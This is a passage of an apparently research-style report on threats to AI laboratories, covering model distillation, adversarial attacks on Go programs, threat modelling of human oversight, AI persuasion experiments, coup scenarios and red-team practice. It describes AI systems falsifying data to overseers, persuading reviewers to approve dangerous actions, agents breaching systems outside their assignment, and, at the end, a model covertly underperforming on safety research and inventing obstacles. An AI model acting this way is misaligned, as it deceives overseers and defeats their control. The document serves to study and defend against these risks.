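Extraction is the hardest of these attacks to distinguish from normal use because every customer receives the model's answers. The US agencies' advisory on distillation shows that rivals consider it worth doing on a huge scale, but does not measure how much ability each copy gained.

*AuditBench* gives a small controlled example of distillation, which Sheshadri and colleagues used to create some of their test models. For each hidden behaviour, they trained Llama on 3,000 conversations in which Claude had acted it out, along with 3,000 ordinary ones. This was enough to transfer the behaviour reliably, but each behaviour was one narrow habit. Copying a model's general ability would presumably take far more data.

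A model's answers can also pass on traits that nobody meant to copy. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on apparently unrelated text from another model picked up that model's hidden traits. This happened only when both models came from the same base model. So a rival with a different base model would probably not inherit a secret loyalty this way, but a developer that trains its next model on the current one's output might. It is therefore worth recording where AI-generated training data came from, even when the text looks harmless.

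### Weaker testers and superhuman Go programs

Testing a superintelligence would mean finding flaws in a system more capable than the testers. The best-known evidence that this is possible comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. They trained another program solely to beat it, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

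The attacking program lost to human amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting by luring it into serious blunders that a person would avoid. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost. A Go expert on the team then learned the strategy from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

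Searching more positions before each move made KataGo harder to beat but did not stop the attack from working. Even when it searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 36 of 50 games.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. The results below also include Wang and colleagues' earlier test of the developer's defence. In each row, the attacker was trained or adapted to beat the version listed.

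| Go program | Attacker's win rate | Positions the program searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with no special defence, 2022 | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo trained on examples of the attack, 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo with further training of this kind, 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

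Training on a known attack worked well against that attack, but researchers could still train new attackers to beat the improved program. Many of the new attacks were variations on the old one that a human player would find no harder to handle, but the defended programs did not generalise from one to the next. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when the program searched 4,096.

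Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be unusually easy to make a Go AI secure. An attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well already requires coping with a hostile opponent. An AI agent that reads email and runs code faces a much wider range of attacks. The exploitable flaws in Go AIs therefore suggest that very capable general systems will have such flaws too, which is encouraging for testers but worrying for anyone who relies on such a system to resist attackers.

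But the result may not carry over to a superintelligence. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, which Tseng and colleagues suspect caused its blind spot. A system trained on a wide range of human knowledge might notice what any amateur can see. The researchers could also query a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and could tell from the result of each game whether an attack had worked. A tester looking for a secret loyalty has no such clear result. And KataGo plays the same way whether or not someone is testing it, whereas a superintelligence might recognise the test and hide the flaw.

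GPT-Red is a closer comparison, since OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5 and it still found some successful attacks on the newer GPT-5.6. But the gap in capability between those two models is far smaller than the gap between people and a superintelligence, and GPT-Red had also received a lot of specialised training.

Finding one flaw is also much easier than finding them all. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and studied its games for about three years before Wang and colleagues published the attack, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

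## The people in charge: a structured analysis and experiments on persuasion

Tests cannot find every flaw in a model, so organisations also rely on people to watch it and step in when something goes wrong. An attacker who can deceive, replace or disable those people may not need to defeat anything else. Ditz and colleagues analysed this danger by applying the usual steps of threat modelling to human oversight, as if it were a computer application. They focused on high-risk AI in settings such as medicine and public administration, but human oversight at an AI laboratory would have most of the same parts.

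### Overseers in the diagram

The data flow diagram has six parts: the AI system, the overseers, the software they use, and three outside parties (users, the overseers' superiors and an external advisory board). The AI system sends the overseers data about how it is running, and they feed this into their software, which helps them decide whether to intervene. They can then correct the AI or shut it down.

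Five trust boundaries, which Ditz and colleagues call privilege boundaries, run between these parts.

| Boundary between | What crosses it | Who has more rights |
|---|---|---|
| Users and the AI system | Requests and answers | The AI system |
| Users and overseers | Feedback and reports of problems | Overseers |
| The AI system and overseers | Operating data one way, interventions the other | Overseers |
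| Overseers and superiors | Reports up, instructions down | Superiors |
| Overseers and the advisory board | Guidelines | Overseers, because the board has no rights within the system |

No boundary separates the overseers from their own software, so bad advice from it reaches them unchecked. The software also depends on data that the AI system supplies about itself. If the AI falsified that data, the software could mislead the overseers while working as designed. A laboratory could guard against this by taking some measurements, such as power use and network traffic, from equipment that the AI cannot control.

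### What overseers need

The analysis lists the assets an attacker might target, including the overseers' login credentials, sensitive data about users, and the goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ditz and colleagues add four conditions for effective oversight, taken from work by Sarah Sterz and others.

An engineer on a night shift who can halt an AI agent has to know enough to recognise that the agent is misbehaving and to foresee what halting it would do, which the paper calls epistemic access. The command to halt has to work (causal power). The engineer has to be in control of their own actions (self-control), which exhaustion or a threat to their family could prevent. They also have to want to do the job properly (fitting intentions), and a bribe or poor working conditions could change that.

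Losing any one of these conditions can be enough to defeat oversight. For example, an honest, alert and well-informed engineer cannot stop the system if the halt command is broken. The conditions are useful in a threat model because each can fail without any breach of passwords or firewalls.

### STRIDE applied to people

Ditz and colleagues then go through the six STRIDE categories and propose a minimum set of defences. The table matches each defence to the threats it seems best suited to.

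| Category | Threat to oversight | What it undermines | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An outsider, or the AI itself, acts under an overseer's identity | Self-control, because the overseer no longer decides what happens in their name | Training against deception, encryption |
| Tampering | Someone corrupts the model or what it reads, so that it behaves in ways the overseers do not expect | Knowledge | Records of components and training data, encryption |
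| Repudiation | A bribed or threatened overseer, or a misaligned AI, does something forbidden and hides it | Any of the four conditions | Training, disclosure of conflicts of interest, safe ways to report pressure |
| Information disclosure | An outsider reads what passes between the AI, the overseers and their software | Confidentiality | Encryption |
| Denial of service | An attacker cuts overseers off from their software or from the AI | Knowledge and power to intervene | Traffic monitoring and filtering |
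| Elevation of privilege | The AI gains rights similar to the overseers' and overrides them | Power to intervene | Intrusion detection, red-team exercises |

The AI appears as a possible attacker in three of the six categories, which is more than most oversight rules account for. However, several of the repudiation threats depend on altering the logs, and none of the proposed defences specifically protects them. The tamper-proof records that Nadella recommends would help fill that gap. Ditz and colleagues present their list as a starting point and advise each organisation to estimate how easy each threat would be to carry out and how much damage it could do.

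STRIDE itself has a larger gap, because none of its six categories fits well when an AI persuades an overseer, in ordinary conversation, to approve something dangerous. The overseer logs in under their own name, uses rights they really have and leaves an accurate record. The four conditions describe this case better, because the overseer now believes something false about the AI and has lost the knowledge that oversight depends on.

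### Failure without an attacker

Overseers can also fail when nobody is attacking them. The best evidence comes from coding agents, many of which ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While they worked on coding tasks in a test environment, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

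Fatigue explains only part of this failure, since people who had seen few requests still approved about five in six dangerous commands. Testers who knew that the code was not their own may also have been less careful than they would be at work. But real users also approve 97% of permission requests, although this alone does not prove carelessness because most of those requests are probably harmless. The figure is more worrying because users reject 39% of plans when the same tool asks them to approve a whole plan. People seem to review better when requests are rare and easy to understand.

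*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but gave little idea of what it would do to the files. For example, someone who approves a short command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains.

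Besides habit, routine approval may reflect pressure to deliver work on time, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make approval decisions. One interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and was unsure whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking every step to watching the work as a whole.

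Most remedies have drawbacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that an "always allow" setting reduces interruptions by quietly widening what the user trusts. Confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, reportedly cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%, but it works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

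Anthropic prefers an automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. The testers caught six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Anthropic was promoting the check as a product, and its success rate on planted commands is weak evidence of how well it would work against a superintelligence that knew how it worked. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which is sensible only if these reviews are rare and clear enough for people to do them well.

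### Persuasion by AI and by experts

Persuasion differs from fatigue because a persuaded reviewer reads the request and agrees to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who ranked human intelligence, which includes persuading people, as their top priority, but those experts had human spies in mind. Experiments can now compare AI directly with skilled human persuaders.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about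 a non-political topic.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The elite debaters chose the topics they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Background | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 online workers | 4.7 |
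| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 of the same people, after about eight hours with a tool that let them study and practise against the AI | 9.7 |
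| AI | Six leading models | About 13 |

No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI won mainly because it wrote more. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

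This gives persuasion a rough counterpart to the bandwidth cap on model weights, because an organisation can limit how much an AI writes to its overseers. The limit is much weaker, though, because the slowed AI still matched coached elite debaters, and a superintelligence might need far fewer words to persuade people. The experiments ended in May 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour, using small sums of real money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

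When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters a lot to a political campaign that needs votes in the autumn, but much less to an attacker who needs an engineer to approve one request, because the approval stands even if the engineer later changes their mind.

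### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

People in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks.

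One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
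| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words that named the policy, or were in the open chat | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The estimated effect of 1 percentage point was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Users whose earlier conversations suggested more such chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further, so low exposure does not fully explain the result.

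Part of the tenfold gap probably comes from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the covert mentions were weeks old. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. That is still under a third of the open effect, and Velez and colleagues warn against interpreting the 24-hour result as causal.

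Users rated the covert chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they trusted the two about equally. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors could find it by comparing its answers over time. An AI laboratory can compare the messages its models send to staff in the same way.

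### From paid participants to trained staff

None of these experiments tested persuasion on people with authority over an AI system. Applying the results to such people means asking which differences from the experiments would help the attacker and which would help the defender.

A lack of openings held back the covert chatbot, but an AI that wanted to seem safer than it was would mostly avoid this problem, because its overseers discuss its work with it as part of their job. Another test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation, since the chatbot did not have to wait for its topic to come up. During the four weeks before the main experiment, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to be either positive or balanced about it. The positive version shifted views by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and much of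 the shift remained three weeks later.

Long contact could help either the staff or the AI. Staff who work with a system every day might learn when to doubt it, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliably helpful adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

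These results may not apply to overseers, since five short conversations differ from a working relationship and the first of the four experiments used psychology students. But the dependence on feedback is a serious problem for overseeing a superintelligence, because the further its work goes beyond what people can check, the less often they will discover that it misled them. Personalisation may add to the effect of long contact. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from language models every day for five days, and the models that adapted to their users changed how those users approached seeking advice and sharing information. An overseer's willingness to share information with an AI is worth protecting from such influence.

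Expertise gives some protection. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found that people who reported more professional experience relied less on the AI's suggestions, although time pressure increased the influence of its advice on final judgements. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered questions about skin disease on their own, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so taking the AI's advice was usually right.

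Physicians sometimes gave up a correct answer when the AI had a wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Still, the physicians were looking at the evidence, as good reviewers do, and a superintelligence might be very good at supplying evidence that looked right.

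It is harder to extrapolate to consequential decisions, because moving 13 points on a scale is much easier than breaking a security rule when doing so could get someone fired. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions with somewhat higher stakes in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one option in public policy, finance or health, and participants could then commit to acting on their view, including with money.

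The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the effects differed between subjects and countries, so they may not be the same for security decisions. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so a monitor that counted such tactics could miss the most damaging conversations.

Averages may also mislead because an attacker does not have to persuade the average employee. Small chances add up, as they do with repeated break-in attempts. An attacker with a 1% chance of persuading each of 200 people would have about an 87% chance of persuading at least one, if the attempts were independent. If the attacker needed two particular people to agree, the chance would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. This is a good argument for requiring two approvals. But the low figure does not hold if both people rely on the same summary from the same AI, so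 the rule protects most when they get their information separately.

Together, the experiments support treating persuasion by AI as a real threat to overseers, but they do not show how often it would work on trained staff. Ditz and colleagues recommend training as one defence, and it may well help against phishing and bribery, which follow recognisable patterns. It is less clear how to train overseers to resist a good argument without also teaching them to ignore correct advice.

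### Leaders who misuse their access

An overseer may also be the attacker. Ditz and colleagues cover bribed and ill-intentioned overseers, and list superiors' access as a way into the system. But none of their threats starts with a superior, and nobody in their diagram can overrule one. The research organisation Forethought starts its analysis with the people at the top.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse orders or warn others. AI systems better than the best human experts could replace many of these people and obey a single leader. Few organisations develop the most capable AI, and few people run those organisations. A chief executive or senior official might restrict the strongest system to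 themselves, citing security or productivity, and so gain an advantage in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design over anyone who might stop them.

That leader could use the system to plant secret loyalties in later models, which other institutions might then adopt without knowing about the loyalties. A human conspiracy on this scale would need many engineers, any of whom might talk, but Forethought suggests that no other human would have to know if the leader had an obedient AI workforce.

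The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and some of its routes also require governments or armies to rely on AI. It rests on reasoning and imagined scenarios, with no record of cases to draw on. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an article from a careers-advice organisation that takes the danger seriously, collects the main objections:

- Power may stay distributed. AI may reach a ceiling in abilities such as persuasion, no developer may gain a lasting lead, and voters, courts and the press will defend their own influence. A leader who suspected that the AI was misaligned might not dare to use it.
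- Concentration could reduce other dangers. A single developer would have no rivals pushing it to cut corners on safety, and fewer people would have access to tools for making biological weapons.
- Countermeasures could backfire. Government oversight of companies, for instance, might make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.
- The forces behind concentration may be too strong for anyone to stop.

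In reply to the point about safety, 80,000 Hours argues that the struggle to become the sole developer could itself make people reckless. It also notes that regulation and international agreements could reduce the other dangers without handing control to a few people. These are fair replies, but they leave the likelihood of a coup very uncertain. A threat model needs only the more modest claim that one senior person may be able to switch off safeguards that everyone else has to obey. An organisation can check this by reading its own permissions.

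Threat modelling in particular could backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that a detailed threat model could be more useful to someone seeking power than transparency rules or audits. Detailed scenarios are therefore among the details worth keeping private.

Compartmentalising work and keeping access lists short make a model harder to steal, but they also reduce the number of people who might notice an executive misusing it. Forethought recommends making security hold even against senior executives and giving several independent parties access to the same capabilities. The conflict between preventing theft and preventing misuse by leaders is partly avoidable, since an outside auditor can use a model, or inspect records of its use, without receiving a copy of the weights.

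Forethought admits that a determined leader might remove the safeguards, but replies that one person acting alone cannot cancel laws or technically enforced contracts, and that some leaders would think of seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. This reply is more convincing for the head of a company with a strong regulator than for a head of state who appoints the regulator.

Ambitious leaders could also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power. The AI would have to deceive a careful engineer, but it might only have to offer help to an executive who already wanted the safeguards gone. Forethought considers a coup whose leader wrongly believes that the AI is loyal, and thinks the coup might succeed at first, before the AI took power for itself.

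## Red-team exercises: how testers stand in for a stronger attacker

An organisation can check many of its safeguards by hiring a red team to attack them. This works well for an ordinary company, because the testers are about as skilled as the criminals they imitate. But if an AI laboratory expects an attack by a leading state or a superintelligence, its testers will be less capable than the attacker, so their failure to get in is only weak evidence that the attacker would fail too.

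An invented example shows how little a failed attack can be worth. Suppose a laboratory's security staff think there is a 50% chance that their system would stop a top-grade state attacker. They hire a commercial team that can break into one in five of the systems that such a state could break into, and none of the others. If the team fails, the chance that the system would stop the state is:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

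If staff are 50% confident that a system is secure against a stronger attacker, and their red team can break into one in five of the systems that attacker could, a failed attempt by the red team raises their confidence to only 56%. A team that could break into nine in ten of those systems would raise it to about 91%. Nobody can estimate the equivalent share for a superintelligent attacker.

No commercial service can fully simulate OC5, RAND's top grade of attacker, so Gekker and colleagues propose writing detailed specifications for top-tier exercises at AI laboratories. The testers would look for ways to steal weights and algorithmic insights and to sabotage critical computing work. No general standard for such exercises exists yet. Organisations often give red teams too few resources, forbid methods that a real attacker would use, or have no way to make anyone fix what the team finds.

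### Privileges in place of skill

Testers are given some of what a state would have gained through skill and patience. For example, they can start with the password of an employee whom a state might spend a year recruiting. Gekker and colleagues suggest the four privileges in this table, and the last column adds what each one leaves untested.

| Privilege | What it stands in for | What remains untested |
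|---|---|---|
| An insider's credentials | Recruiting, deceiving or hacking an employee | How hard it is to get the credentials |
| Access to the internal network | Using a "zero-day", a software flaw that its maker does not know about | Whether there are more unknown flaws further in |
| Access to the building | Breaking in or getting past the guards | Whether the guards would have stopped an intruder |
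| Full knowledge of how the system works | Years of spying | How much an outsider could really learn |

If testers who start with one engineer's credentials manage to copy the weights, any attacker who has the same credentials and is at least as skilled could copy them too. This is true whether the attacker is a criminal or a superintelligence, and regardless of how the attacker got the credentials.

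A failed attack is still harder to interpret. It is evidence that the remaining barriers can hold against people with the testers' ability, starting point and time. It doesn't show how likely an attacker is to reach that starting point. It also shows little about an attacker who is better at the remaining steps, because giving testers a password, for example, saves them only the work of getting one. Organisers could reduce this problem by starting the testers behind each layer of defence in turn, but they might then miss an attack that combines weaknesses in several layers.

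The substitution is especially useful for persuasion, because no red team can write messages as convincing as a superintelligence's might be. Gekker and colleagues include simulated human intelligence among the methods a team may need, so a member of staff could instead play someone the attacker has already won over, and the testers would find out how much damage that person could do. They could study an AI insider in a similar way, by starting with the permissions of one of the company's own agents.

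Giving testers extra privileges does not give them ideas that no human has had. Gekker and colleagues also want the assumed privileges to reflect realistic intelligence about the adversary. Governments have such intelligence about rival states, but nobody has it about a superintelligence, so the organisers would have to guess, and it would be safer to assume too much access than too little.

The method also creates a danger, because a red team with passwords, building access and a full description of the defences is a group of new insiders. Anyone who steals the team's notes also learns how the laboratory is defended. Gekker and colleagues therefore want the specifications to cover how to share such information safely.

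### What counts as getting in

Penetration testers, who try to break into systems with the owner's permission, usually count a test as successful if they gain access they should not have, such as to a server or a database. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that this definition of success is too narrow for systems that rely on AI. They would also count finding any feasible way for an attacker to make the AI behave in a way that defeats the system's purpose.

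One example is an AI assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. A tester plants instructions in material that the assistant later reads, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert and never passes it to a human analyst. A conventional test might record no breach, because the tester has stolen no password and changed no database, even though the assistant has failed at its job.

Not every mistake by an AI would count. Allahbakhsh and colleagues require four things:

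- a stated threat model;
- a feasible route for the attacker;
- behaviour by the AI that testers can observe;
- harm to one of the system's stated purposes.

An AI may respond differently when given the same input again, so testers should report how often an attack works and under what conditions.

This standard also covers attacks that involve no break-in, such as an AI persuading an overseer to approve something dangerous. Testers who checked only for stolen access would miss such an attack.

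Somebody has to write down the system's purpose precisely enough for testers to recognise a violation. This is fairly easy for an assistant that sorts alerts, but much harder for a research agent whose purpose is to do good safety research. The definition also fits awkwardly when the AI is itself the attacker, because nobody has to induce the bad behaviour. Allahbakhsh and colleagues still include misaligned agents among the dangers that testers should cover. Because they illustrate the proposal with an imagined case, their paper better supports changing what testers look for than any claim about how much more testers would find.

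### Teams, deadlines and retests

Gekker and colleagues want specifications to state how many person-years of elite expertise and how much money a red-team exercise requires. If the guidance is vague, a company could underfund the exercise, restrict it heavily and still claim to have complied. For each grade of attacker, the specification might set the team's size and depth of expertise, the length of the exercise and how much internal code the testers see at the start. It should also state which aggressive methods they may use, such as tricking staff or testing physical security.

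The team needs experts in both AI systems and ordinary security. Otherwise it might overlook the software that runs the model, the training process, or who can access the training data and the saved copies of a partly trained model. Gekker and colleagues also want testers to consider whether an attacker who took over the company's internal AI tools could use them to work faster. This is sensible because those tools may already have access to much of what the attacker wants.

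Some exercises should take place without the security team's knowledge. Defenders who expect a test may monitor more carefully, which would make detection look better than it is. Exercises should also use different strategies, since a red team that repeats its favourite methods will keep testing the same defences.

Red-team exercises can only be so realistic. A hostile state can blackmail an engineer, but a red team can ethically only pretend to have done so. Gekker and colleagues also warn that organisations may reject specifications that are too rigid. A laboratory might reasonably refuse a test that could interrupt an expensive training run, even though a saboteur would be trying to interrupt it.

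Finding a flaw is useful only if someone fixes it. Gekker and colleagues suggest, for example, two weeks to fix urgent problems and four weeks for high-priority ones, followed by a retest to confirm that the repair works. They also want rules for deciding when a flaw calls for a design change, because patching one flaw may leave similar ones open, as happened with the Go program KataGo. A retest should therefore try variations on the original attack as well as the attack itself.

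The proposal is weaker on enforcement because it leaves deadlines to company policy or regulation, though it suggests outside accountability where the stakes are highest. A company that ignored its last red-team report could ignore these deadlines too.

Gekker and colleagues also ask what a company should do about weaknesses that the testers find but cannot exploit. If the expected attacker is much more capable than the testers, these findings may be the most valuable part of the report, even though it would be natural to give them the lowest priority.

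### How three researchers got into OpenAI

A security firm's break-in at OpenAI in 2026 shows how quickly a near miss can become a working attack. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), the attackers were three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, who used Anthropic's Claude to help them. They were doing security research, so they reported what they found, and OpenAI paid them through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws.

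*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes how researchers combined two weaknesses, one in the third-party software that ran OpenAI's community forum and one in OpenAI's own sign-in system. This gave them access to an employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and through it to an internal code repository. They proposed one harmless change to the code to prove they had access, and avoided looking at sensitive information.

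Hacktron says it got from the initial discovery to the repository in less than 72 hours, as quoted in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid $6,500.

Most of the details come from Hacktron, which sells security tools and benefits from the publicity. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers took over several employees' accounts, while Bradbury mentions access to only one. But OpenAI's repair and payment support the central claim. In November, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron to test the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

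The three researchers worked for three days, although they had been looking for flaws at AI companies for some months. By comparison, RAND's OC3 grade, two below the top, assumes ten experienced professionals working for several months. The success of such a small team is therefore strong evidence that much better attackers could have used this route. The researchers stopped at the repository, so their success is not evidence that they could have reached the model weights.

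OpenAI had already announced a partnership with the firm SpecterOps in 2025 for continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, SecurityWeek reported. The forum may have been outside the scope of those tests, in which case the lesson is about the scope rather than the testers' skill. Attackers can ignore the scope of an exercise, so a threat model should record what the testers were not allowed to attack.

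The change of AI model during the work matters most for a threat model. According to Bradbury, the researchers found the forum weakness with Claude Opus 4.8 but could not use that model to build an attack that worked reliably on the software's default version. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, and the researchers used it to build a working attack overnight. A red team that finished before the release might have reported a weakness it could not exploit, and a company that repaired only proven attacks would have left that weakness open.

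Test results can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the system. It makes sense to retest after each major advance in AI models as well as after each repair, starting with near misses from earlier reports. Even a two-week deadline may be too long if an attacker can get from a first discovery to internal code in three days.

OpenAI has since raised its top bug bounty to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). That is about 26 times what Hacktron received. Gekker and colleagues also recommend rewarding testers for thorough work, because a team on a fixed fee may do the minimum. Bounties have the advantage of paying for successful attacks, the results a laboratory can interpret most confidently, but they do much less to show that an area without reports is secure.

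### AI models as testers

If AI can make attackers stronger, it can do the same for testers. OpenAI's GPT-Red had already found more successful prompt injections than human competitors in the same scenarios, and the Hacktron case extends the evidence from prompt injection to breaking into a company.

VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes an earlier experiment by Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three Hacktron researchers. Pedhapati used an older Claude model to attack an outdated version of the software behind the Chrome browser. This took about a week, 20 hours of human guidance and $2,283. The $2,283 is less than a quarter of the maximum budget for an OC2 attacker, RAND's second-lowest grade. The work on the forum software took only one night, but the targets were different, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

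AI agents have also broken into real systems without anyone asking them to. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in hours, when a skilled human would have needed weeks. Some weeks earlier, the agents had worked together to exploit a flaw in the infrastructure for OpenAI's own security tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). These cases are good evidence of skill because they weren't staged demonstrations. They also show that AI agents used as testers could become a security problem themselves by attacking systems outside their assignment.

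OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, an announcement from November 2026, introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI calls the model a major leap in security research, though this is the developer's judgement of its own product. The same month, OpenAI announced a security sprint in which its staff and researchers from the firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack the company's own defences. Including outsiders is a good idea because they may try attacks that neither the staff nor the models would suggest.

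A model's safeguards can also block defenders. When Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate the intrusion with Anthropic's Claude models, safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands. These safeguards are meant to stop criminals, but they don't affect an attacker who uses a model without them. OpenAI offers some vetted users a less restrictive model. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August 2026, complies more readily with requests for authorised research into software flaws. Security teams would benefit from arranging such access before an emergency.

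AI testers should do most to narrow the gap between testers and attackers when the attackers are people using similar models. A laboratory may have a temporary advantage over these attackers, because it can test its defences with a new model before outsiders can use that model against them. AI testers help less if the attacker is the laboratory's own most capable AI. An older model would be weaker than the attacker, as human testers are, and a copy of the attacker might share its blind spots or its aims.

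### When the tester holds back

A capable AI tester may also do less than its best. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing.

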